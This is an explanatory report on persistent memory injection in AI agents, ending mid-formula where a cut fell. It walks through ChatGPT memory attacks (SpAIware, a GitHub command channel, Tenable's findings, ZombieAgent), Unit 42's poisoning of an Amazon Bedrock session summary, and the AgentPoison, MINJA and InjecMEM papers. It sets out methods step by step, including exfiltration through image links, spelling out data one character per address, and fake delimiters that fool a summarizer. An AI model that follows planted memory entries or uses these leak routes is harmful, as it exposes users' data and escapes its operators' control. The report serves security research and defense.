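# Persistent memory injection: planted instructions that carry into an AI agent's later tasks

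## How an agent's memory carries text into later tasks

Persistent memory injection is an attack on an AI agent in which text that the agent reads during one task enters its stored memory and changes what it does in a later task. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools and reading the results. The software that supplies the model's tools, instructions, files and control loop is called a harness. The agent's operator is the person or group that runs it and sets its goals. The attack depends on persistent memory, which is anything an agent stores in one session and can read in a later one. Many agents now have this kind of memory. Security researchers demonstrated the attack on ChatGPT in 2024. By 2026, several groups were measuring it step by step on recent models and on the memory software that developers build into agents.

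### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the harness assembles this sequence before each step from the user's request, the earlier conversation, the tool calls so far and their results. A web page that the agent has just opened therefore sits in the same sequence as the operator's instructions. Language models have no barrier comparable to the separation of code and data in conventional secure software. Developers label and delimit each part of the sequence to mark its source, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

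Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the text in an email, document or web page that the agent will open while working, and never talks to the agent. For instance, an agent summarizing a mailbox may read a message telling it to forward the mail elsewhere. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction from a successful attack, in which the model follows that instruction instead of doing the user's task.

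*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps explain why the labels fail by showing that a passage's style can outweigh its label inside the model. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, on identical passages under different source labels, so the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the probes on a real conversation. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, which stayed at 85% when the researchers relabeled the entire conversation as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the final step of leaking the data succeeded in 2% of the attempts with the least role confusion and 70% of those with the most.

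In the same experiments, which used OpenAI models released in 2025, plain injected commands got only 0 to 2% of agents to upload a secret file on nearly all the models. With forged reasoning attached, the rate was 56 to 70%. Models have become good at refusing injections that look like known attacks, but this is different from keeping track of who wrote each piece of text.

### Four kinds of persistent memory

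The simplest kind of memory is a list of saved facts that the software loads into every conversation. ChatGPT's saved memories, launched in April 2024, began this way. According to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement *Dreaming*, the model saved them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip. The user can ask the model to save something, and the model can also save what it judges useful. The second route lets in outside text, because any document the user attaches is part of what the model reads when deciding what to save.

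Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested this write step by hiding text in ordinary documents to get the model to save a false fact about the user. When the model controlled its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 saved false facts about the user's preferences or beliefs in 99.8% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2%. For entries intended to steer later actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. If an agent loads its full memory list into a later task, any false entry it saved is loaded too.

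Automatic session summaries are saved without the user having to ask. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can produce them, although the service no longer takes new customers, according to AWS's *Retain conversational context across multiple sessions using memory*. The developer turns summaries on once, and the service keeps its memory for 30 days by default and up to 365 days, according to AWS's *Enable agent memory*. The summary appears only after the session ends. A setting in AWS's *SessionSummaryConfiguration* determines how many recent summaries go into the agent's prompt. Anything in the conversation that the summarizing model condenses can shape the summary.

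Since April 2025, ChatGPT has similarly used a background process to synthesize memory from many past conversations, and OpenAI rebuilt the memory system around that process in 2026. Depending on plan and region, memory can also draw on library files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and anyone who knows a user's Gmail address can put text in that inbox.

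Retrieval memory is a store of records from which the software picks those most similar to the current request. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. After each turn of a conversation, an extraction step selects what to remember and writes it to the store. When a question comes in, the system compares its embedding, a numerical representation of its meaning, with those of the stored records and adds the ten closest records to the model's context. Anyone whose words reach the extraction step can therefore get a record stored, but it is retrieved only when a later request resembles it. Trust does not affect the ranking. An attacker who can guess the later requests can word the record to match them, and Pulipaka and colleagues automated that rewording.

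The fourth kind is the notes, rules and skills that a harness keeps as files. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, people write the rule files and the agent writes notes for itself. Rule files at the top of a project load at the start of every session, along with up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the agent's notes. The detailed notes load only when the agent opens them. Teams share project rules through version control, so anyone who can change the shared file can write to the memory of everyone else's agent.

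Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, gives the agent more freedom to write to memory. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the agent saves entries freely by default, sometimes during a background review after a turn, and the harness copies them into the system prompt when the next session starts. The harness first scans entries for known injection patterns, and an operator can require approval of each save. Hermes also stores reusable procedures as skills, which load in future sessions, according to Nous Research's *Hermes Agent*. Lessons and procedures carried from past tasks to new ones are called experience memory.

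### Write, recall, act

A planted entry is a stored memory whose content someone other than the agent's operator or user chose. To have any effect it must pass three steps. The memory system stores it (write), a later session reads it back (recall), and the agent follows it (act). Pulipaka and colleagues define their attack by the same three conditions, and so does *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), which adds that the stored text need not copy the original. A summary that preserves the attacker's meaning is enough. Since each step can happen only after the one before, the probabilities multiply:

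P(later task changed) = P(write) × P(recall given write) × P(act given recall)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the system stores the planted text with probability 0.6, the agent retrieves it during a given later task with probability 0.5, and the agent then follows it with probability 0.4. The chance that the text changes that task is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

An entry is written to memory once, but the agent can recall and act on it in every later task. Here, the chance that the agent does both with a stored entry in a given task is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If those outcomes are independent across tasks, the chance of at least one effect in n later tasks is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ), which is 0.40 after five tasks and 0.54 after ten. It can never exceed 0.6, the chance that the entry is stored at all.

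In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured the whole chain from planted text to later tasks. They appended one passage to one tool result in the first session of a series. The agent then did ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session with retrieved memory added. The table gives their results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five open-source memory systems, before any tuning of the planted text.

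| Memory system | Stored (% of runs) | Recalled (% of later tasks) | Followed when recalled (%) | Later tasks changed (%) | Runs with at least one changed task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 38.7 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 24.7 |

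The recall column includes runs in which nothing was stored, so multiplying it by the share followed when recalled gives the share of tasks changed. Mem0 and Graphiti have nearly the same figure for different reasons. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts and often loses the planted text at the write step. Graphiti stores almost everything, but its search returns short statements of relations between things, which can leave out the planted text. In some cases, tuning the text against each system helped the attacker most at the act step. With Letta, it raised the share followed when recalled from 23.6% to 64.1%.

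Per-task rates can understate how many runs the attack affects. In a harder test, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. With Memora, the planted text changed only 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of runs contained at least one changed task. Those runs averaged about 21 later tasks. If each task had independently had a 5.32% chance of being changed, about 68% of runs of that length would have contained a changed task. The changes are therefore probably concentrated in some runs, though the varying length of the runs also plays a part.

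### What persistence adds to prompt injection

An ordinary injection lasts as long as the session that contains it. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misrepresents where a user wants invoices sent. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, while one that stores the claim as a preference may apply it to every later invoice.

The source of a planted memory may be gone by the time an agent acts on it. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, according to OpenAI's help page, and a memory can also outlast the email or web page it came from. Deleting the original entry may not remove the planted instruction either. When an agent follows a planted entry, the record of that session can also be saved to memory, creating a second entry with the same content. Yang and colleagues found such second entries in all five systems.

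Planted text can also affect tasks unrelated to the one during which it entered memory, though how often depends on the memory. Pulipaka and colleagues used a separate model to select relevant memories and tested entries intended to steer an agent's actions. On tasks close to the entry's subject, that model recalled 94 to 98% of entries, and the agents acted on 60 to 89% of those recalled. On distant tasks, it recalled 13 to 18%, and the agents acted on 6 to 17% of those. Selection by relevance thus protects unrelated work fairly well. A notes file that loads at the start of every session lacks this protection, so the attack's success depends on whether the agent acts on the text.

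Screening text when it is stored also has limits. *MemPoison* (2026) describes entries that stay dormant until an ordinary event triggers them, and others that look plausible individually and do harm only when the software recalls them together. Storage can also move text from a tool result, the part of the input with the least authority, into the system prompt, which has the most.

The planted text can also harm people who never saw it. A colleague may work from the same project rules, or a customer may receive the redirected invoice, without having opened the document that contained the text.

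Criminals, states and authorized testers also use agents to break into computer systems, and these agents must read text that the target's defender controls. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, their survey of automated penetration testing, that some designs keep long-term memory that carries lessons from past tasks into future ones. Could a defender plant an entry in an attacking agent's memory and so redirect its later operations against other targets?

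## ChatGPT and Amazon Bedrock: instructions saved in an assistant's memory

The earliest evidence that a stranger's text can be saved in an agent's memory comes from consumer assistants, and ChatGPT has the longest record. Between 2024 and 2025, three separate teams planted entries in its memory. Most of OpenAI's known changes in response limited how data could leave ChatGPT afterwards and did less to prevent the entries from being planted. A 2025 demonstration on Amazon Bedrock Agents instead planted instructions through the summary that the software writes when a session ends.

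### The false memories of May 2024

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, tested ChatGPT's memory soon after its launch. According to Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* (2024), the model saved a memory by calling a tool, and the software listed the saved memories at the end of the system prompt in later conversations. He tested whether a third party's text could trigger the same tool call, using a Google Drive document, an uploaded image and a web page.

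Rehberger easily planted memories with the document, which listed things to remember about the user. When he referred to it in a conversation, ChatGPT saved each bullet point as a separate memory and used these memories in a new conversation. Text in an image could also plant memories. Rehberger found that one injection could create dozens of false entries or delete all of the user's memories.

Planting a memory through a web page was harder. ChatGPT read the page but did not call the memory tool. Rehberger at first suspected that the software blocked tool calls once outside text had entered the conversation, but further tests ruled this out. When the page asked for a picture and a saved memory together, ChatGPT did both on at least two or three attempts. An instruction that waited for a later message from the user also worked a few times. The protection probably depended on how the model,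 or a second model screening the text, reacted to certain wording, so other wording could get past it.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability, treating a false memory like any other unwanted model output. Rehberger objected that a stranger could now change or erase data in a user's account and so affect every later conversation. The next demonstration supported his objection by using the same unwanted memory write to steal data.

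### SpAIware: a leak that outlasts the conversation

The theft relied on an older weakness in how ChatGPT displays images. To show an image from the web, the model writes the image's address and the user's app fetches the image. The address can include extra text, which whoever runs the server can read in its logs. An injected instruction can therefore get the model to put part of the conversation into an image address, and the app sends that text to the server without a click from the user. Rehberger had reported this weakness to OpenAI in April 2023.

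OpenAI responded in December 2023 with a link check called url_safe, which Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* described on the day the check appeared. Before displaying an image, the ChatGPT web app sent the image's address to an OpenAI server, which classified it as safe or unsafe using criteria OpenAI did not publish. The check still let small amounts of data through. Rehberger made a separate image address for each of the 36 letters and digits, and nine of them passed, enough to spell "hi" one letter at a time.

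A bigger problem was that the app had to request the verdict, so OpenAI had to add the check to each of its apps separately. The iPhone app did not have it in December 2023, and in 2024 Rehberger reported that the macOS and Android apps lacked it too.

Rehberger combined this gap with the memory tool and called the result SpAIware. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024) sets out the chain on the macOS app:

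1. The user asks ChatGPT to read an untrusted web page or document.
2. Text in it gets ChatGPT to save a memory, which is an instruction to attach the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to an image address on the attacker's server.
3. The software loads that entry into each new conversation.
4. ChatGPT follows the entry as the user chats, and the app fetches each image without checking the address.

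The image can be invisible, so the user sees a normal reply. One visit to a web page thus exposed every later conversation.

Rehberger sent OpenAI a working demonstration in June 2024. The injected text stopped working in July, but he found a workaround. In September OpenAI fixed the leak in version 1.2024.247 of the app, and Rehberger presented the attack publicly on September 20. OpenAI had extended memory to free accounts at the start of that month, according to the security news site The Hacker News.

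The fix brought the link check to the macOS app, where it took effect after the write, recall and act steps. ChatGPT could still save the planted entry, load it and try to follow it, but the app would no longer fetch the image. According to Embrace The Red, a website or document could still store any memory. Many planted entries do their harm in the answer itself, such as a false medical fact or a preference for one company's products. The fix did not stop these entries because they don't need to send data to an outside address.

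### A saved entry that fetches new commands

The SpAIware entry held a fixed instruction. In his next entry, Rehberger told ChatGPT where to look for instructions, so the attacker could choose them later. Rehberger reported the work to OpenAI in October 2024, presented it at the Black Hat Europe conference that December and described it in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* (2025).

The attack began with an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub, a public discussion page that anyone can usually create. When the user had ChatGPT read the issue, it saved the entry. From then on, it read another GitHub issue at the start of each new conversation and carried out the command there. One command changed the name that ChatGPT had stored for the user. Another made it generate a picture based on the user's memories, several of which earlier commands had planted.

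ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already opened, so a second visit to the same address would have returned the old command. Rehberger solved this by putting a counter in the planted entry. ChatGPT raised the number by one, saved it back to memory and opened the issue with that number. The memory held both the attacker's instruction and ChatGPT's progress in following it.

GitHub addresses passed url_safe, so an attacker could use the site to deliver commands. The attacker could not use it to receive stolen data, because only GitHub's owner, Microsoft, can read the site's logs. Rehberger found an approved domain where the attacker could see incoming requests in Microsoft's Azure cloud storage, which lets the owner of a storage account read the log of requests to it. Anyone can open such an account, so a check that approves the whole domain also approves addresses that an attacker controls.

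Rehberger recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before storing a memory and stop calling tools automatically once a conversation contains untrusted text. Both measures would apply when a memory is written. His third recommendation was to revisit url_safe, and most of OpenAI's later published work addressed this.

### Tenable's seven findings

These demonstrations used the models and apps of 2024. The security company Tenable began reporting problems to OpenAI in December 2024 and continued its research after GPT-5 was released. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes a barrier between web pages and memory. ChatGPT opens web pages through a separate model, SearchGPT, which cannot see the user's memories. An attacker who uses a page to take control of SearchGPT should therefore find little to steal.

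However, ChatGPT reads SearchGPT's answers, so an instruction from an untrusted page can still get past the barrier that keeps the page away from the memory tool. Tenable placed text on a page that made SearchGPT end its answer with an instruction to ChatGPT. When the user sent another message, ChatGPT processed the conversation again and followed the instruction, which appeared on its own side of the conversation. Tenable used the same method to make ChatGPT save a memory that caused every later response to leak data.

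Tenable counted this handover as two of its seven findings, one for the current conversation and one for memory. Three others concern how the injected text arrives:

- An attacker leaves it in the comments under a blog post, and the user asks ChatGPT to summarize the post.
- An attacker builds a website on a narrow subject, which ChatGPT finds when the user asks about that subject. The site shows the injected text only to SearchGPT.
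- An attacker sends a link that opens ChatGPT with a prompt already filled in, which ChatGPT submits automatically.

Another finding is that ChatGPT's website did not show text placed after the first word on the opening line of a code block, a display bug that could hide SearchGPT's instruction in a reply that looked clean. The remaining finding is that url_safe always accepted bing.com addresses. Microsoft's Bing search engine lists each result under a bing.com address that redirects to the real site. An attacker cannot add text to these addresses, so Tenable had Bing list one page for each letter, and ChatGPT then loaded the pages for the letters of the stolen text in order.

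OpenAI was slow to deal with the most serious of these. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* records a full report on December 10, 2024, and no fix by March 2025. Tenable reported the memory attack on December 30, and its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* records no fix in mid-March. Tenable did most of the research on GPT-4o. It confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5 and demonstrated three of them on that model, but it demonstrated the memory attack only on GPT-4o. Pulipaka and colleagues provide better evidence on newer models, since their documents got GPT-5.5 to save false facts in nearly every trial.

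OpenAI responded to the finding about prefilled links by improving its link check, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*. To guard against automatic submission, it also began using a browser header that indicates whether a request comes from another site. Microsoft (2026) found numerous real attempts to use prefilled links to plant lasting product recommendations in assistants' memory. A button on a web page opens the user's assistant with a prompt that includes a request to remember the recommendation. Such links exist for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The planted text arrives as the user's own message, so even a perfect separation of user instructions from web content would not stop it.

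### ZombieAgent and the order of operations

By September 2025 OpenAI had made it much harder to send data out through web addresses. ChatGPT would open an address as it found it, but would not add anything to it. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two restrictions that OpenAI had also put on memory. ChatGPT could not use memory in a chat where it had already used a connector (a link to an outside service such as Gmail), and it could not open an attacker's address that came from memory.

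Radware, a security company, got past both restrictions by reversing the order. ChatGPT could not use memory after a connector, but it could read memory first and then use a connector. The attack started when the user shared a file with ChatGPT, because files could still write memories. The file planted two rules. One was that whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT would look for an email from the attacker with a particular subject line and do what it said. The other was that ChatGPT would save any sensitive information the user mentioned. The attacker's addresses were in the email, so the restriction on addresses from memory did not apply.

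The email supplied a ready-made address for every letter and digit. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening these addresses in order, without having to alter any. To keep the characters in the right sequence, Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position, so a block of ten characters needs 36 × 10 = 360 addresses. Radware also used memory to cause harm without leaking data, by changing a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice.

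Radware reported the attack on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it 81 days later, on December 16. The two restrictions on memory are the clearest example here of OpenAI limiting memory itself. They blocked particular sequences of actions, so the designers must anticipate the new sequences that each added text source or tool makes possible.

### What OpenAI limits in late 2026

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the company's current approach to links. A crawler builds an index of public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT can open an address automatically only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, ChatGPT must try another site or the user sees a warning. An address that ChatGPT has just composed from a user's private data will almost never be in the index. OpenAI says one reason it doesn't rely on a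 list of trusted sites is that such sites can redirect to other addresses, which Tenable's Bing addresses had exploited.

An attacker can still spell out data through requests to existing addresses, which OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* (2026). Any sizable website probably has 36 indexed pages that could stand for the letters and digits, and an attacker could prepare thousands. Each request carries one character if there are 36 pages, and 12 bits, or a little more than two characters, if there are 4,096. Rehberger suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, which would make long messages harder to send. He considers the new rule a significant improvement and notes that OpenAI does not claim it addresses prompt injection.

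OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) likewise argues that filters cannot reliably recognize a well-written injection, so developers should limit the damage when one succeeds. It also reports that most known attempts to make ChatGPT send out secrets fail because its training leads it to refuse. This is compatible with the very high write rate that Pulipaka and colleagues measured on GPT-5.5, because saving a preference is a normal use of a memory tool and looks less suspicious than sending a user's data to an unknown server.

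Users who want stricter limits can turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced for organizations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts on June 4, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It restricts web browsing to stored copies of pages and switches off features such as agent mode and deep research. But OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that the feature does not change memory, and that instructions hidden in an uploaded file can still affect ChatGPT's behavior. So a file could presumably plant a memory entry while Lockdown Mode is on. The user can also turn the mode off for a single chat, where an entry planted earlier could influence ChatGPT with live browsing and the disabled features available again.

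The security company Check Point found that, even in Lockdown Mode, HTML previews in ChatGPT's desktop app could send chats to an attacker without any action by the user, and OpenAI fixed this on September 18, 2026, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The flaw became widely known in November through reports such as The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). As with SpAIware two years earlier, the data leaked through the way one app displayed content. Rehberger had warned early in 2026 that some OpenAI developers might not know about the link protections or apply them.

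As of December 2026, instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory have far fewer ways to send data out than they had in 2024. However, OpenAI has not described any change that makes it impossible to plant them.

### Amazon Bedrock: planted text in a session summary

In all the ChatGPT attacks above, the model saved the planted entry by calling its memory tool. In October 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, planted an entry in an agent that had no such tool. *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes the agent, a travel assistant that Unit 42 built on Amazon Bedrock Agents. It could book, look up and cancel trips, and read web pages. It ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with AWS's default prompts and with memory turned on. Each user had a separate memory, so an attack on one user could not spread to others. The researchers left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's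 filter for harmful content and prompt attacks, switched off.

In this scenario, the attacker has no access to the assistant and persuades a user to give it a link. The linked page is a guide to national parks that also contains hidden text, which browsers don't display. The assistant read the page and answered the user's question normally. It gave no sign of the hidden text, which was aimed at the model call that would later summarize the session.

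For that call, Bedrock inserts the whole conversation into a prompt template, between markers that show where it begins and ends. The conversation includes the results of tool calls, so it contains the text of the web page. The researchers put false markers in the page, which made the conversation appear to end partway through the page and resume further down. They placed the attacker's instructions in between, where the developer's instructions to the summarizing model would normally be. An invented exchange between user and assistant then repeated the attacker's instructions.

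AWS's default template probably helped the attack. It requires the summary to cover at least the user's goals and the assistant's actions, which leaves room for other topics, and it includes an instruction never to forget any detail. The resulting summary described the real goals and actions correctly, but it also contained the attacker's instructions under an invented topic about validation.

Several days later in the scenario, the user came back to book a flight. Bedrock had placed the stored summary among the system instructions for the new session. The assistant booked the flight, but its plan also included a step from the planted entry. It put the booking details into a web address and sent them out by opening that address with its page-reading tool, the same tool that had let the attacker's text in. The user saw an ordinary confirmation.

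Unit 42 showed the work to Amazon before publishing it. Amazon welcomed the research but said that such attacks are easy to prevent by applying Guardrails with its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 agrees that Bedrock's own protections can stop this attack, naming Guardrails and an optional preliminary step in which a model judges whether the user's input is safe. It does not call this a vulnerability in Bedrock, since any agent that reads untrusted text has the same problem.

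Amazon's answer leaves it to developers who build on Bedrock to know that memory creates the risk and to turn on the protections. Unit 42's demonstration shows what can happen on one model with few safeguards. Unit 42 gives no success rate for any step and no results with Guardrails switched on.

### What the user can notice

When a model saves a memory through a tool call, the write is a separate event that software can display. ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice above its reply, which the user could click to read the new entry. The notice appeared in Rehberger's 2024 tests and again in Tenable's. Rehberger considered it the main sign that something was wrong. The notice is weak protection because it appears after the entry has been saved and depends on the user clicking it.

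Because saving a memory is a separate event, the harness can also intervene. It can ask for approval, limit how many entries the model saves at once, or refuse the call if the conversation contains outside text. OpenAI took this approach when it restricted ChatGPT's use of memory after a connector had been used.

A session summary offers no comparable moment, because Bedrock writes one after every session when the feature is on. The write itself is therefore never suspicious, and by then the user has finished. The summarizing model also has less reason to refuse. A tool call to save something at a web page's request is unusual, but a summary should mention a web page the user read during the session. A defense must therefore judge the text, either before the summarizer reads it or after it writes the summary. AWS offers logs of every prompt and response and a trace of the agent's steps, which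 would reveal a planted entry to a developer who looked but don't help the person booking the flight.

Summarizing can also work against the attacker, because a summary leaves things out. In the MemoryDojo experiments, Mem0's extraction step often dropped the planted text.

In June 2026, OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory around background synthesis, which made writes to memory less visible. Users can read and correct a summary of the resulting memories, but OpenAI says the summary may omit details, including some from sources that the page does not list individually. ChatGPT may also show the sources behind a personalized answer, but OpenAI does not promise a complete list. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user complained of losing a list that had been used to configure ChatGPT. Some accounts can still switch back to that list.

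The attacks on ChatGPT's memory described here all predate the June 2026 system, so they don't show how often its background process would keep a planted instruction. That process can draw on more outside text than before. In 2025 Radware found that ChatGPT could not use memory after using a connector in the same chat, but OpenAI now lists content from connected apps among memory's possible sources. A simpler protection for a single risky document is to open it in a temporary chat, which does not create or update memories unless the user later saves it as a regular chat.

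## AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM: poisoned records in retrieval memory

In the 2024 attacks, ChatGPT loaded every saved memory into every conversation. Retrieval memory loads only the few records that best match the current request, so the agent can follow a planted record only if the software retrieves it. Researchers have made such attacks work with less and less access. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) wrote records directly into the store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that planted records through ordinary questions. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needed only a single interaction.

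### How the software finds a record

An embedding model turns each text into a vector, or list of numbers, and the software looks for the stored vectors closest to that of the new request. *Lyfe Agents* (2023), a paper on simulated social characters, uses the standard measure of closeness, cosine similarity:

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

Here q is the vector of the request and k is the vector of a stored text. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the request is (0.6, 0.8). A record at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and one at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The division changes nothing here because all three vectors have length 1. If the software retrieves one record, it takes the one at (0.8, 0.6).

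Many of the agents that AgentPoison and MINJA target store records that pair an earlier request with the reasoning or actions that answered it. When a new request arrives, the software finds the records with the most similar requests and adds them to the prompt as worked examples. A planted record is therefore retrieved if its request is similar enough to the new one, and its solution then influences what the agent does next.

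### AgentPoison: editing the store

In AgentPoison, Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who can add a few records to the store an agent retrieves from. Each planted record pairs an ordinary request, with a short trigger phrase inserted, and a harmful action. The attack is meant to make the agent retrieve these records when a later request contains the phrase, and to leave its behavior normal otherwise.

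The attack depends on the choice of phrase. An optimization procedure looks for one that moves requests containing it close together in the embedding space and far from the clusters of ordinary requests, so that their only neighbors are the planted records. The phrase must also keep the harmful action likely and read naturally enough to pass a check by a small language model. The procedure starts with a phrase related to the agent's task and replaces one token at a time, using the embedding model's gradients to pick promising replacements. This requires the embedding model's weights, but phrases tuned on one embedding model generally worked on others, including an OpenAI model available only through its API.

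Chen and colleagues planted 20 records in the memory of a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, 4 in that of a question-answering agent with 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 in that of a hospital-records agent. The hospital agent originally had only four stored experiences. Almost every attack they compared did well against so small a store, so they added 700 more. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the results are dated.

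The software retrieved only planted records in an average of 81.2% of trials. When it did, the agent chose the target action in 59.4% of cases. The harmful final outcome, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of trials. AgentPoison's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches only the retrieval step.

The outcome rate is also higher than the product of the first two rates, 0.812 × 0.594, which is about 48%. The gap was widest for the question-answering agent on Llama 3. In one configuration, retrieval succeeded in 58.4% of trials and the target action followed in 22.5% of those, yet the harmful outcome occurred in 72.3% of trials. That agent answered 47.5% of questions correctly without an attack, so the 72.3% probably includes failures that the planted records did not cause.

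The weakest assumption is that the attacker can both alter the memory store and get the trigger phrase into a user's later request. Chen and colleagues point out that some agents retrieve from outside services or from public sources such as Wikipedia, which an attacker could edit. Getting the phrase into the request is harder, because a user has no reason to type anything like it. The wording need not be exact, though. When the researchers rephrased the trigger, the harmful outcome still occurred in 50 to 58% of trials.

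### MINJA: planting records through questions

Dong and colleagues removed both requirements. Their attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker picks a victim term and a target term, such as two patients' numbers, and tries to make later questions about the first patient return the second patient's data. Anyone asking about the first patient will include that patient's number, so the attacker does not have to insert a trigger.

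The difficulty is that the agent, not the attacker, writes the solution half of each record. MINJA gets the agent to write it as follows:

1. The attacker designs *bridging steps*, a short piece of reasoning that links the two terms. For the patients, it is a false claim that one patient's data are now filed under the other's number.
2. The attacker asks an ordinary question about the victim term and appends an *indication prompt*, which leads the agent to produce the bridging steps at the start of its own reasoning. The software stores the question and the answer.
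3. The attacker repeats the question with the last part of the added text removed. The software retrieves the previous record as an example, so the agent produces the same reasoning with less prompting. This is *progressive shortening*. After four or five rounds the question looks entirely ordinary, but the stored answer still contains the false link.

A later user's question closely resembles the final record, which makes retrieval likely.

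Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, the hospital-records agent that AgentPoison had attacked, and a question-answering agent of their own, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions, which the paper counts as successful injections. Afterwards, they used the false reasoning in answering 76.8% of test questions containing the victim term, ranging from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o. The 76.8% covers all those questions, whether or not every injection had worked, so multiplying it by the injection rate would count failed injections twice. On DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, the question-answering attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

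These rates come from memory stores where planted records were common. For the shopping and hospital agents, the researchers used 15 attack questions per pair of terms and shortened each four or five times, which could leave 75 to 90 planted records beside about 50 ordinary ones. When they raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on patient numbers fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, while its success rate on shopping stayed near 97%. They suggest that questions about different patients are short and similar, so the agent is more likely to retrieve ordinary records instead of planted ones.

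Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on one pair of patients with only two attack questions. Starting from an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six correct records already stored, two of them about the victim, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. On Llama, the injections still worked almost every time, but the model followed the correct examples.

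The defense worked partly because the software retrieved few records. In a variant with four attack questions, retrieving ten records instead of three brought the attack's success rate back up to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. This agent also ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, which penalizes a question with attack text attached. The results therefore show that a few correct records can defeat a small attack, but they provide little evidence about an attack that leaves 75 planted records.

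MINJA's weakest assumption is that users share a memory. If each user has a separate store, attackers can poison only their own unless they take over someone else's account. Some products do share memory. Hongtao Wang and colleagues give the example of workplace assistants that serve a whole chat channel and build up context from everyone in it. Their paper, *MemPoison*, has the same name as the unrelated study of dormant entries discussed earlier.

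### InjecMEM: one interaction and a whole topic

Tian and colleagues limited the attacker to one interaction and set a broader goal. The planted text should affect the agent's answer to any later question on a topic such as health, however the user words it.

Their main test system, MemoryOS, keeps recent exchanges in a short-term queue and then files older ones under topics. A stored exchange is a page, and a group of pages on one topic is a segment. The software files a page under every segment for which this score reaches a threshold:

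sim = λ × cosine + (1 − λ) × keyword overlap

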